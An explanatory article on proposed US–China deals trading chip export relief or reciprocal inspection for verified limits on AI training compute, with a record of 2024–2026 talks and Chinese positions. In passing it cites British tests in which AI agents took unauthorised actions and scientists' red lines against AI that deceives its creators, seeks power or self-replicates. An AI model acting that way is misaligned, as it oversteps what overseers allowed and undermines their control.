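# Proposed US–China bargains over the verification of AI limits

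## What the two governments would trade and where talks stand

Proposals for limiting advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often involve a bargain between the United States and China. Each government would accept restrictions on what its laboratories build and let the other verify compliance. Inspections require a country to give up some secrecy, so the proposals offer American chips, shared research, or an equal right to inspect the other country's data centres in return. No such bargain exists as of early December 2026. The two governments have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they have not published any limits or ways to verify them.

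### Limits, compute and inspection

An AI limit is an agreed restriction on developing or using advanced AI. The usual example is a cap on the computing power, or compute, that a developer may use to train one model. Training is the long run of calculations that gives a model its abilities. The compute comes mostly from specialised chips, and a large developer puts many thousands of them in a data centre.

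Governments would presumably like to limit what a finished model can do, such as help someone build a weapon, rather than the calculations, which are not dangerous in themselves. But it is hard to write such a rule in a form a foreign inspector could check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that the ideal might be a rule that restricts dangerous development directly, perhaps with international approval of a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe. It focuses on compute instead because AI safety is still too poorly understood for such a rule. Chips suit a treaty in some ways, because an inspector can count them and they pass through a narrow supply chain that governments could watch.

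Compute is still an imperfect measure of what a model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less compute, so a cap that looks strict one year permits more capable models a few years later. They are also getting better at splitting a single training run across many sites, so a government that wanted to cheat would not need one enormous data centre. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres, of which there are many.

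Verification is how one state checks that another is keeping an agreement. In the scheme that Scher and Thiergart describe, inspectors first have to find the chips. They visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras so that none leave unnoticed. A chip could also report its rough position by answering signals from servers around the world, if engineers could stop its owner from tampering with it. Inspectors then have to find out what the chips are doing. The operator keeps a register of computing jobs, and inspectors re-run a sample of them to check that the register is accurate. The operator also has to show that the unexplained chip time is too short for a forbidden training run. Inspectors could start counting chips immediately, but most of the more sophisticated methods need years of research first. Where the technology is missing, Scher and Thiergart often propose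 more access instead.

The bargaining starts with intrusiveness, meaning how much access to sites, equipment and secrets a check demands. For now, greater confidence requires more intrusive checks, and the country under inspection bears the risk. A foreigner who counts the chips in a military data centre learns where it is and roughly how much work it can do. Re-running a training job means handling the code and data, which are the trade secrets a company's rivals would most like to have. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing the re-runs in a data centre that both governments trust not to leak, which they call a tall order. They also want early work on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since a thief who copies the weights has the model. They still think states could probably verify many agreements, even at short notice. But they assume committed leaders on both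 sides, and governments offer concessions because that commitment may be lacking.

### The concessions on offer

Four concessions come up again and again.

Chip access means relief from the US export controls that restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, chipmaking equipment and remote computing. It benefits China and the American companies that sell the chips, while Washington gives up part of its lead. Shared safety research helps both countries if it prevents an accident in either, though the country with the weaker laboratories probably learns more. In joint evaluation, the two countries test models for dangerous abilities together or share their methods and results. This gives each government earlier warning about the other's models and is most useful to the one that now knows less. Mutual data-centre monitoring lets each government see the other's chips in exchange for revealing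 its own, so the government more worried about hidden work abroad gets the better deal.

The proposed offers serve different purposes in a negotiation. Chip access is a side payment, a benefit separate from the limits that makes an unwelcome agreement worth signing. Mutual monitoring relies on reciprocity, with both sides accepting the same duties and access, so it addresses complaints about fairness more than complaints about the burden. A government that objects to foreign inspectors as such will still object if it can send its own abroad. Joint evaluation and shared research would demand less of the two governments than chip access or mutual monitoring, and could start before any limit exists. That also makes them weak incentives, since a government that can have them anyway has no reason to open its data centres in exchange.

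The underlying disagreement is about risk. Each government has its own tolerance of undetected cheating, meaning the highest chance of a serious hidden violation that it will accept before it prefers no agreement. Suppose a set of inspections would leave a one-in-ten chance of missing a serious covert AI project. One government might accept that because it expects a successful cheat to gain a few months at most and prefers the agreement to an open race. The other might refuse anything worse than one in fifty because it thinks a single successful cheat could leave it permanently behind. Their tolerances differ because they disagree about how bad losing would be, not because either has miscalculated.

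To satisfy the stricter government, inspectors would have to see more sites and more of what happens in them, and the more relaxed government would have to accept visits that it regards as pointless or as spying. There may be no terms that both prefer to having no agreement. A side payment, such as a shipment of chips, can make the more relaxed government willing to accept the visits. It does not make inspectors better at finding violations, so it will not produce an agreement if the stricter government demands more than any inspection could deliver.

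### What the leaders agreed in 2026

The official talks are far from any such bargain. They restarted in Beijing during Donald Trump's state visit of 13 to 15 May 2026. *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on 19 May that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments on AI. The White House's account of the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases and renewed access for American beef, but does not mention AI.

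The reason for the omission is unclear. Washington may have thought a promise to talk was too minor to list, or may not have wanted to publicize it. The Chinese account proved correct, since the talks did begin. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) considers the decision to talk significant mainly because the two governments had held no official AI dialogue since May 2024.

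Trade negotiators on both sides now do most of the coordinating on AI, according to a Reuters report cited in a commentary on the summit from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai. Fudan University expects this to pull the dialogue toward export controls, and at least in form, the dialogue has moved that way. China's commerce ministry placed the first session inside the eighth round of trade consultations, held in the United States in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This is convenient for anyone who hopes to trade chips for inspection, since the same officials handle both subjects, but it also means those officials have to divide their time between AI safety and tariffs.

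Neither government came to the September summit in Washington advocating limits on AI. The heads of several American AI companies had just called for stricter regulation of the most advanced systems, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had argued that this would need Chinese cooperation. Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to give China the advantage. China's leadership and Chinese-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering designed to give the United States the advantage. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports both reactions. They suggest that each government might at first see a proposal for limits from the other as an attempt to gain an advantage.

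Xi's visit ended on 25 September with two commitments that both governments confirmed in writing. The two countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November, and agreed on a bilateral communication channel for incidents, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The State Council, China's cabinet, published almost the same sentences, but with the exchange to take place "in" November rather than by November.

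The two governments' accounts differ more in what they call the technology than in substance. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the State Council's account and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) use "AI" throughout. The choice of word matters little, but the discrepancy is a small reason not to treat one government's summary as proof of what the other would sign.

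Neither commitment limits anything. The White House did not define an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The two governments can make checkable promises when they want to, since the same summit set Chinese coal imports at no less than 10 million tonnes in each of the next two years. Analysts in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, were more positive. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw the working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability less dependent on the two leaders. That seems fair, and an incident channel is useful in its own right, but it is much less than allowing inspectors into data centres.

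Officials then gave differing accounts of what the dialogue was for. According to Stan's report, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Guo, in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), welcomed the bilateral talks but wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel for governing AI. In October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, went further and proposed that the two countries discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" together, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Such rules and standards are close to what Kratsios had ruled out, but they need not involve inspection, and Wang did not offer inspections.

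Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest American description of an agenda on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models and to set up a direct line for alerts. The longer version in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that the testing would come before a model's release, and that Trump had been reluctant in September to add guardrails for fear of losing the American lead. Of the four concessions, a modest form of joint evaluation is the one that an American official has publicly proposed. Bessent attached no condition to it and asked for no inspection in return. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement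 of who would staff the alert line or what would follow an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to a short news summary, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not use the word "guardrails". In it, Xi calls for closer communication and coordination against the security risks of AI, so that it "always remains under human control", and Trump asks for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". It seems unlikely that Trump had accepted binding rules, given the headline of a Euronews article from the same day, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

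The most specific American claim about the Shenzhen meeting concerns weapons. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. His wording varies in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. He refers first to "any military decisions" and then to "major" military actions and operations, which is a much narrower promise. Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention military AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. If the understanding is real, it extends one from 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*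 had called the 2024 understanding the only concrete one on AI between the two countries. Neither understanding includes a way to check compliance.

Meanwhile, the US became less likely to offer the concession that would benefit China most directly, access to advanced chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on these chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, remained the best that China could buy under licence, and that Chinese buyers had ordered few of them. He also called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. An official with that view will want large concessions in return for giving up any of the lead, and low Chinese demand for the H200 raises doubt about how much China would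 concede for the chips now on sale.

It is unclear whether the November session of the dialogue took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count the leaders' conversation there as the exchange they had promised. Neither Xinhua's account of that conversation nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview mentions a separate session. Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne lists two pieces of unfinished business for that meeting, a set of tariff cuts and the future of the tariff truce.

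## What China asks for and what it refuses

Chinese officials have made much the same requests since the first official AI talks in 2024. They want Washington to lift its chip controls, deal with China as an equal, respect Chinese authority over Chinese computers and data, and stop using security as a reason to slow China's development. They also often say they want AI to be safe, but they have not publicly proposed a cap on AI development or a way for foreigners to check one.

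### The official position

China's foreign ministry set out its position in the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). Most of the plan's thirteen points concern growth and cooperation, in areas such as data centres, clean power, shared datasets, open-source software, and AI for farms and hospitals. Only one point deals mainly with safety, and it calls for timely risk assessments, a system for testing AI, shared information about threats, and ways to trace misuse. A separate point, on helping other countries build up their AI industries, suggests platforms for countries to recognise one another's safety assessments. This is about as close as the plan comes to verification, and each country would presumably still run its own tests.

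The plan does not propose a limit on compute or call for inspectors. The ministry released it at an international conference in Shanghai, where developing countries were an obvious audience, so it may be a poor guide to what Beijing would sign in private. Still, the priorities had not visibly changed a year later. In July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, and other departments issued a new plan for AI cooperation. It covers eight areas, including better access to computing power and more open-source development, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

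Beijing's demand for chips rests on a principle it also applies to older technologies. In *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper, the State Council Information Office argues that rules against dangerous weapons should not stop countries, especially developing ones, from using the same technology peacefully. It applies this argument first to nuclear power and chemistry, then to AI, where it wants to eliminate "deliberately created sci-tech barriers". On this view, the United States already owes China relief from chip restrictions. An American negotiator who offers that relief in return for inspections is asking China to make a concession to end a policy that Beijing considers illegitimate.

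Chinese officials also care about how the two countries treat each other in talks. In September 2026, Guo Jiakun described the AI dialogue as part of a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", Xinhua reported. Xie Feng, the ambassador in Washington, called for "a race of catching up with one another" in which nobody has to lose, according to *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026).

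Bessent had taken a different tone in May, when he said the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and that it would put American best practices and values into AI models and spread them around the world. In *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), three research assistants at a Fudan University centre for AI governance interpreted these remarks as an attempt to write global rules from a position of strength. They also saw an American official publicly treating China as a peer, which they found more welcome.

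The same analysts object to the terms on which Washington licenses chips. Under rules from January 2026, the US government takes a share of the revenue, and the chips must pass through the United States for testing. The analysts argue that Beijing could see the payments as a tax on its data centres and the testing as an opportunity to install a backdoor, a hidden way into the hardware. They think China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" in place of fair market access. A deal that trades chips for inspections would face the same problem, because Washington would insist on being able to stop the chips if China broke the deal. Approval would still be conditional, although China would at least have negotiated the conditions.

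### The Geneva talks of 2024

The two governments held their first official AI dialogue in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and American accounts of it are unflattering to China. McGuire writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the United States sent leading technical experts to outline the largest shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. McGuire led US–China AI policy at President Biden's National Security Council, so the account is well informed, but McGuire is also a participant in the dispute and now argues for tighter controls.

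Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, gives a similar but milder account, in which the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted, and the two delegations had simply expected different conversations. Singer, who works at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, cites no source for this account, so it may not be independent of McGuire's.

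The Chinese foreign ministry published its own summary, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated. A diplomat, Yang Tao, led the Chinese delegation, which also included officials from the science and industry ministries, the planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The summary lists agencies rather than people, so it does not show whether anyone on the Chinese team could discuss model testing in any depth. On the American side, it lists the National Security Council, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Commerce runs the chip controls, so the Chinese officials had an obvious reason to bring them up.

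Nobody disputes that the Chinese officials complained about American restrictions. The Chinese government's website carried CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), which records China's "solemn position" on American "restrictions and repression". That sentence comes near the end, after passages on the risks of AI and the role of the United Nations, whereas McGuire treats the complaint as the main subject of the meeting. The order is weak evidence of how the officials spent their time, since governments write these summaries for the public. The Americans raised their own complaint about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", according to the American broadcaster PBS.

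Before the talks, American officials told reporters that they did not expect concrete agreements, as Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) noted. The article also quotes Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who saw no sign that American hardliners would change their attitude.

The Chinese officials probably thought they were on topic. A government that regards chip controls as the main obstacle to its AI industry will object to them at a meeting about AI. Analysts at RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, thought it impossible to separate such talks fully from the rest of the US–China relationship. The Geneva record therefore shows that chips mattered a great deal to Beijing. It is much weaker evidence that Beijing had no interest in safety, which McGuire comes close to concluding.

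### Why inspection is a harder request

Inspectors who check an AI limit have to enter data centres, which fall under the Chinese government's long-standing doctrine of cyber sovereignty. As the State Council Information Office defines it, each country has jurisdiction over the information infrastructure and data on its territory and may protect them from interference and theft. A government can still invite inspectors in, but the doctrine means that Beijing would treat access as a concession it can withhold or withdraw.

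The closest thing to Chinese commentary on data-centre inspection concerns an American draft rule that would not have applied to China's own data centres. The rule, which the US Commerce Department withdrew in March 2026, would have set new licensing terms for large chip exports worldwide. In *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), analysts at Fudan wrote that American officials might have claimed the right under the draft to enter foreign data centres, inspect the servers and read the operating logs. Buyers would also have had to disclose their customers and the design of their models. The analysts called this largely "one-way" transparency. They warned that it challenged the host country's judicial sovereignty and would make its data centres look like an American "enclave".

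They were equally unhappy about chips that report their own location, a feature that bills in the US Congress would require. One purpose of the draft rule was to keep computing power away from Chinese companies, so Chinese analysts had reason to dislike it whatever its methods. Even so, the verification proposals involve roughly the same steps of counting servers, reading logs and tracking chips. Reciprocal inspections would resolve the complaint about one-way transparency, but not the one about sovereignty.

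China also objects because it is the weaker side, most clearly in its position on nuclear weapons. In the white paper, the State Council Information Office argues that each country should decide for itself how much to reveal about its nuclear forces, and that transparency about "intentions and policies" matters most for now. In practice, China promises never to use nuclear weapons first but does not let other countries count its arsenal. The office also wants the countries with the largest arsenals to make deep, verifiable cuts before the others join the negotiations.

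There is a sensible military reason for this. A January 2024 estimate cited by RSIS gave China about 500 warheads and the United States 3,708. If an enemy knew where all of a small arsenal was, it might hope to destroy it in one attack, whereas a country with a large arsenal can reveal much more and still have plenty left. Equal openness would therefore be riskier for China than for the United States.

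Something similar probably applies to chips. McGuire expects China to produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. If that is right, an inspector's inventory of Chinese data centres would show Washington how severe the shortage is. It might also show which laboratories rely on smuggled chips and how far they have replaced American chips with Chinese ones. American officials could then target their export controls better. Chinese inspectors would also learn a lot from American data centres, but Beijing cannot cut American laboratories off from Nvidia.

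As the weaker side, China also has to worry that a limit would lock in its disadvantage. A freeze on each country's total stock of chips would preserve the present gap, so China would have a strong reason to refuse it. China would have less reason to refuse a common cap on the compute for a single training run, which would restrain American laboratories first, if they are ahead, and might give Chinese laboratories time to catch up. Even then, American companies would keep whatever they had already built, and export controls could still make it hard for China to reach the cap. China's reason to refuse would be weaker still if the cap came with more chips.

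### How Americans read the arms control record

McGuire, who also worked on arms control with Russia at the State Department, takes a harsher view of China's record, arguing that Beijing has long refused substantive arms control with the United States and has a poor history of keeping the commitments it does make. Strategists in the People's Liberation Army, the Chinese military, have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and they think Soviet concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. McGuire adds that Chinese leaders never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which frightened Washington and Moscow into their first agreements. McGuire concludes that Beijing would see any limit on its AI as arms control and so would resist it.

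The military writings are the most useful part of this argument because they suggest that Chinese strategists really fear being locked into second place, and don't just claim to in negotiations. The charge of poor compliance is harder to assess because McGuire does not name a broken commitment in the article. The Chinese government says it strictly complies with the more than twenty arms control treaties it has signed or ratified, but this is weak evidence because any government would say the same.

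Other Americans have read the white paper less harshly. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, thought detailed openness about the arsenal had never been likely. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) called the document the most definitive Chinese statement on nuclear weapons in about twenty years, but found only a limited explanation of why China is building so many more of them. The build-up weakens the case for secrecy, because China has less need to hide a larger arsenal in order to be safe.

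McGuire leaves out China's record under the Chemical Weapons Convention. China has accepted more inspections than any other member, according to its State Council Information Office. By the end of 2024, international inspectors had made 701 visits, 508 of them to civilian industrial plants. Part of the reason is that China has declared more plants than any other member, so the total is weak evidence of enthusiasm. It does show that the government can tolerate regular foreign inspections of commercial sites. China also supports a binding verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention, and says it would back a verifiable ban on producing nuclear material for weapons.

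These agreements have many members and apply the same inspection rules to countries in the same position. Where a verification system already exists, an international body carries out the checks. None of the agreements lets American officials directly inspect an area in which China feels badly outmatched. The chemical inspections are therefore good evidence that Beijing does not object to all inspectors, but little can be inferred from them about how it would respond to Americans inspecting its best data centres. A data centre is a commercial site, like most of the chemical plants, but both governments increasingly see its AI as a source of military power.

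### Chinese supporters of verifiable limits

Some prominent Chinese scientists have gone further than their government, mainly through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that began in 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), whose red lines forbid, among other things, AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power or deceive their creators.

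The next meeting, in Venice that September, turned to enforcement. Developers would first have to show their own country's authorities that a system would not cross the red lines, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The national authorities would meet and commit to registering models and disclosing information about them, as *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) explains. Over time, an international body could set common standards and verify that each country was applying them. Countries could enforce the standards with rewards and penalties, such as making market access depend on compliance, under the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*.

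A Chinese regulator would examine Chinese developers and outsiders would check the regulator's work, which would fit Chinese ideas of sovereignty better than a team of American inspectors would. The scientists also accept conditional market access, which the Fudan analysts reject when the conditions come from Washington, though the scientists' conditions would apply worldwide, including to American companies. But the red lines restrict what a system can do, and foreign inspectors would struggle to check that kind of rule. The scientists have endorsed outside checks in principle but have not settled how much access a Chinese laboratory would have to give.

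They are established figures in China. Andrew Yao, one of the country's best-known computer scientists, joined the Canadian AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at another meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, according to IDAIS's site, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*. Yao, Xue Lan and Yi Zeng help lead CnAISDA, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. All three have expressed concern that superhuman AI could be deadly, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American research institute, wants an international halt to developing such systems, so it has an interest in finding Chinese allies.

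How much influence these scientists have is uncertain. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought that the government backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions, and that the government's immediate priority was still innovation for economic growth. The concern has since reached *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, which warned in mid-November 2026 that AI could threaten human survival in an "intelligence explosion", a rapid process in which AI systems improve themselves. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), which collects Chinese reactions, notes that the journal did not call for slowing down.

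Foreign policy scholars at Tsinghua University in Beijing have mostly asked for something more modest. Sun Chenghao wants the two governments to name responsible departments, decide which incidents require a warning and hold regular meetings between officials and technical experts. His colleague Zhou Bo would add common rules "if possible". Both spoke to China Daily for *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), just before the September summit. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026), by another Tsinghua scholar, has a more demanding headline and begins with British tests in which AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions.

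Xie Feng has perhaps come closer to the idea of limits than any other serving official. *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* reported that he called on the two countries to "jointly install guardrails and brakes". The word "brakes" suggests something stronger than a hotline, but it is a metaphor from a magazine interview and falls well short of an offer.

### What the demand for chips means

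It is unclear whether Beijing would insist on chip relief before accepting any limit. The Fudan analysts called the chip issue the most "readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity in the AI talks, which makes it sound like a condition. Singer writes that a "chips for safety" deal was "rejected in 2024", so someone may have raised one around the time of the Geneva meeting, though the Chinese summary of that meeting records only a complaint.

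China has not made chip relief a condition for talks. It agreed to the 2026 dialogue without it, and November's tighter chip rules did not keep Xi from meeting Trump. Accepting limits would be a much larger concession than talking, however, and Beijing could reasonably demand more in return. It could also be asking for more than it expects to get. The Fudan University analysts themselves predicted step-by-step consultations on technical questions, not one sweeping relaxation.

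China's demand for looser chip controls may have little to do with AI safety. China made the demand in August 2025 as part of a broader trade deal, according to Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025). Sun, at Tsinghua, treats chips and export controls as matters of competition, separate from shared risks. In the 2025 trade talks, China complained that the controls made it harder for Chinese firms to make their own AI chips. Asking for help with manufacturing is different from asking to buy finished American chips, which Beijing has been reluctant to let its companies do.

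The public record of the leaders' meetings does not make China's priorities clear. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump first said that chip controls "didn't come up", and then said that they did. Washington has not publicly offered to relax a specific control in return for a specific inspection. China's response to such an offer would reveal more about its priorities than another round of general talks.

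## Easing chip export controls in return for verified limits

Neither government has publicly proposed trading chips for verified limits on AI, and few outside writers have. But since 2025 the United States has licensed exports of some advanced chips to China for commercial and diplomatic reasons, and the results give some idea of how a conditional sale might go.

### The case for paying in chips

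Phillips-Robins (2025) reports in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* that Chinese AI developers call a shortage of chips their biggest constraint. Phillips-Robins, who advised the US commerce secretary until 2025, adds that Washington already has the legal power to attach conditions to chip sales. A licence can specify how many chips it covers and when it expires, and officials can revoke it at any time. Few, if any, other US concessions seem as attractive to Chinese companies and as easy for Washington to grant in exact amounts.

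The offer may also be losing value, which is a reason to make it soon. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, does not expect to match Nvidia's H200 until late 2027. Once Huawei can make comparable chips in volume, China will have little reason to admit inspectors in order to buy H200s. Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) concluded in May that easing the controls was already no longer a top Chinese priority, and MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) linked Beijing's fading interest to China's push to make its own chips.

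The case for hurrying applies mainly to older chips, which Washington is already willing to sell. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) points out that Nvidia keeps improving too, and that Huawei's own forecasts imply slower progress. So the H200 will probably be worth less to China in two years, but access to whatever Nvidia is then selling could be worth more.

The United States could also lose less from the trade than China gains. Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, told The Wire China in May 2026 that the controls had left Chinese laboratories only about six months behind. If that is all the controls achieve, Washington would not give up much by loosening them. Chinese companies could still benefit a great deal, because they need chips to serve customers as well as to train new models. But they might use the extra chips for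 training instead, and Washington would depend on the inspectors to notice.

### Who proposes the trade

Mallaby comes closest to proposing this trade outright. He supported the chip controls in 2023 and would not give them up unilaterally now, but he would consider loosening or removing them as a "sweetener" for a safety agreement. He changed his view of China after an eight-day book tour there, during which people kept raising AI safety without prompting. His translator warned him not to read too much into this, saying that few in the Communist Party wanted to do anything but accelerate.

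Under the agreement Mallaby proposes, each government would review new models before release and stop developers from publishing the weights of the most capable ones. This differs from a cap on compute. He does not explain how either country would inspect the other. The ban on publishing weights would need few inspectors, since anyone can see whether a company has published them. It would be much harder for the other country to tell whether a government's private review of a model was serious.

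*US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats relief from chip controls more as a result of the agreement than as a concession made to secure it. It proposes a treaty that would restrict development only when models came close to posing a global threat. A network of national safety institutes that included China would judge which models were safe, and governments would enforce those judgements by controlling compute. Both countries would then face the same hardware rules, replacing the controls that Washington now imposes alone.

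Friedman, a third supporter, is more cautious. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman criticizes AI 2040, a detailed scenario in which the two countries agree to slow AI development under near-total monitoring of the world's compute. Friedman thinks the concessions that would attract China to such a deal are the ones Washington would be least able to accept. But Friedman lists "conditional export-control relief" among several smaller steps that could be worthwhile, and recommends starting with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse. Friedman does not specify which chips or inspections these steps would cover.

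Other writers reject the trade. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the official dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical practices that excludes export controls. McGuire thinks China sees the talks as a chance to extract concessions that would close the gap in AI, according to Domino Theory, an online magazine. The same article quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant who warns that harsher controls would damage any technical dialogue. People sometimes cite this warning as a reason to ease controls, but opposing new controls is different from offering to trade away existing ones.

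Many more people want to sell China chips without asking for AI limits. The Trump administration argues that sales will keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In February, Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) made a commercial case for sales, based partly on the claim that AI progress had plateaued. Events during the rest of the year did not support that claim. Support for commercial sales should not be counted as support for a chips-for-inspection deal. If Washington sells the chips on commercial grounds, it will have fewer left to offer in return for inspections.

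### How far ahead the United States is in chips

The value of a shipment depends on how many chips each country already makes and owns. In December 2025, Phillips-Robins cited public estimates that American firms would make at least 20 times as much AI computing power as Chinese firms in 2025 and at least 50 times as much in 2026. McGuire's 2 percent forecast for 2026 matches the 50-to-1 ratio and may rest on the same estimates.

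The gap in chips already installed is smaller. Phillips-Robins and Tan put it at between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1 in April 2026. China has a large stockpile of Nvidia chips from before the United States tightened its rules in October 2023, and smugglers have added to it since.

Nobody outside China seems to know well how many AI chips Huawei can make. The Trump administration estimated 200,000 for 2025, while SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated about 800,000. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, written in mid-2025, explains that Huawei secretly obtained parts for its chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through two little-known Chinese firms. Estimates that include those parts are much higher, which accounts for part of the disagreement.

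### A yearly quota

Under a quota, China would receive a set number of chips each year and would probably have to declare the chips it already had. Washington could withdraw the benefit by cancelling the next year's chips, but it could not take back those already delivered.

American rules already include a quota of sorts. Since January 2026, Chinese customers may buy up to half as many H200s as American customers do. Phillips-Robins and Tan calculate that this could mean as many as 2 million chips. They would set the quota so that the United States kept eight or nine times as much total compute as China. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, would stop sales whenever that ratio fell below 10 to 1. Neither proposal ties the quota to limits on AI.

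A quota based on a ratio would fit well with inspections, because nobody can set it without knowing how many chips China has. Suppose the United States had the equivalent of 10 million H200s and China had 1 million. Selling China another 250,000 would bring the ratio down to 8 to 1. But if China had started with 1.3 million, the same sale would bring it down to about 6.5 to 1. Moolenaar would have American spy agencies estimate the total every year, but Phillips-Robins and Tan doubt the agencies are suited to the job. Inspectors counting Chinese chips on site would produce a better estimate, and China would have a reason to let them in if a credible count led to more sales.

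Even Moolenaar's rule might allow quite large sales. If American firms really outproduce Chinese firms 50 to 1, they could sell China about 7 percent of their output each year and keep a 10 to 1 lead in new chips. This estimate ignores smuggling and assumes that all the other chips stay in the United States, so the true share would be lower.

China would still have good reasons to dislike a ratio. Each chip Huawei made would reduce the number China could buy from Nvidia, so China would have an incentive to hide some of Huawei's production. A ratio would also lock in the American lead, as a freeze would. A flat number of chips a year would avoid both problems, but Washington would have to accept that its lead might shrink.

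### Older chips only

A second design limits the quality of the chips. Washington would need to check only what its own companies ship, so China would not have to accept inspections unless the agreement separately required them. The benefit would be about as hard to withdraw as under a quota, because Washington could only stop future sales.

The main choice in a deal to sell China older American chips is how to define "older." Trump administration officials reportedly planned to sell chips about 18 months behind the best American ones, so the chips China could buy would improve whenever Nvidia's did. Phillips-Robins and Tan would allow only chips that match the best China can mass-produce. That would rule out Nvidia's H200, which has about 32 percent more processing power than Huawei's 910C and about 50 percent more memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data.

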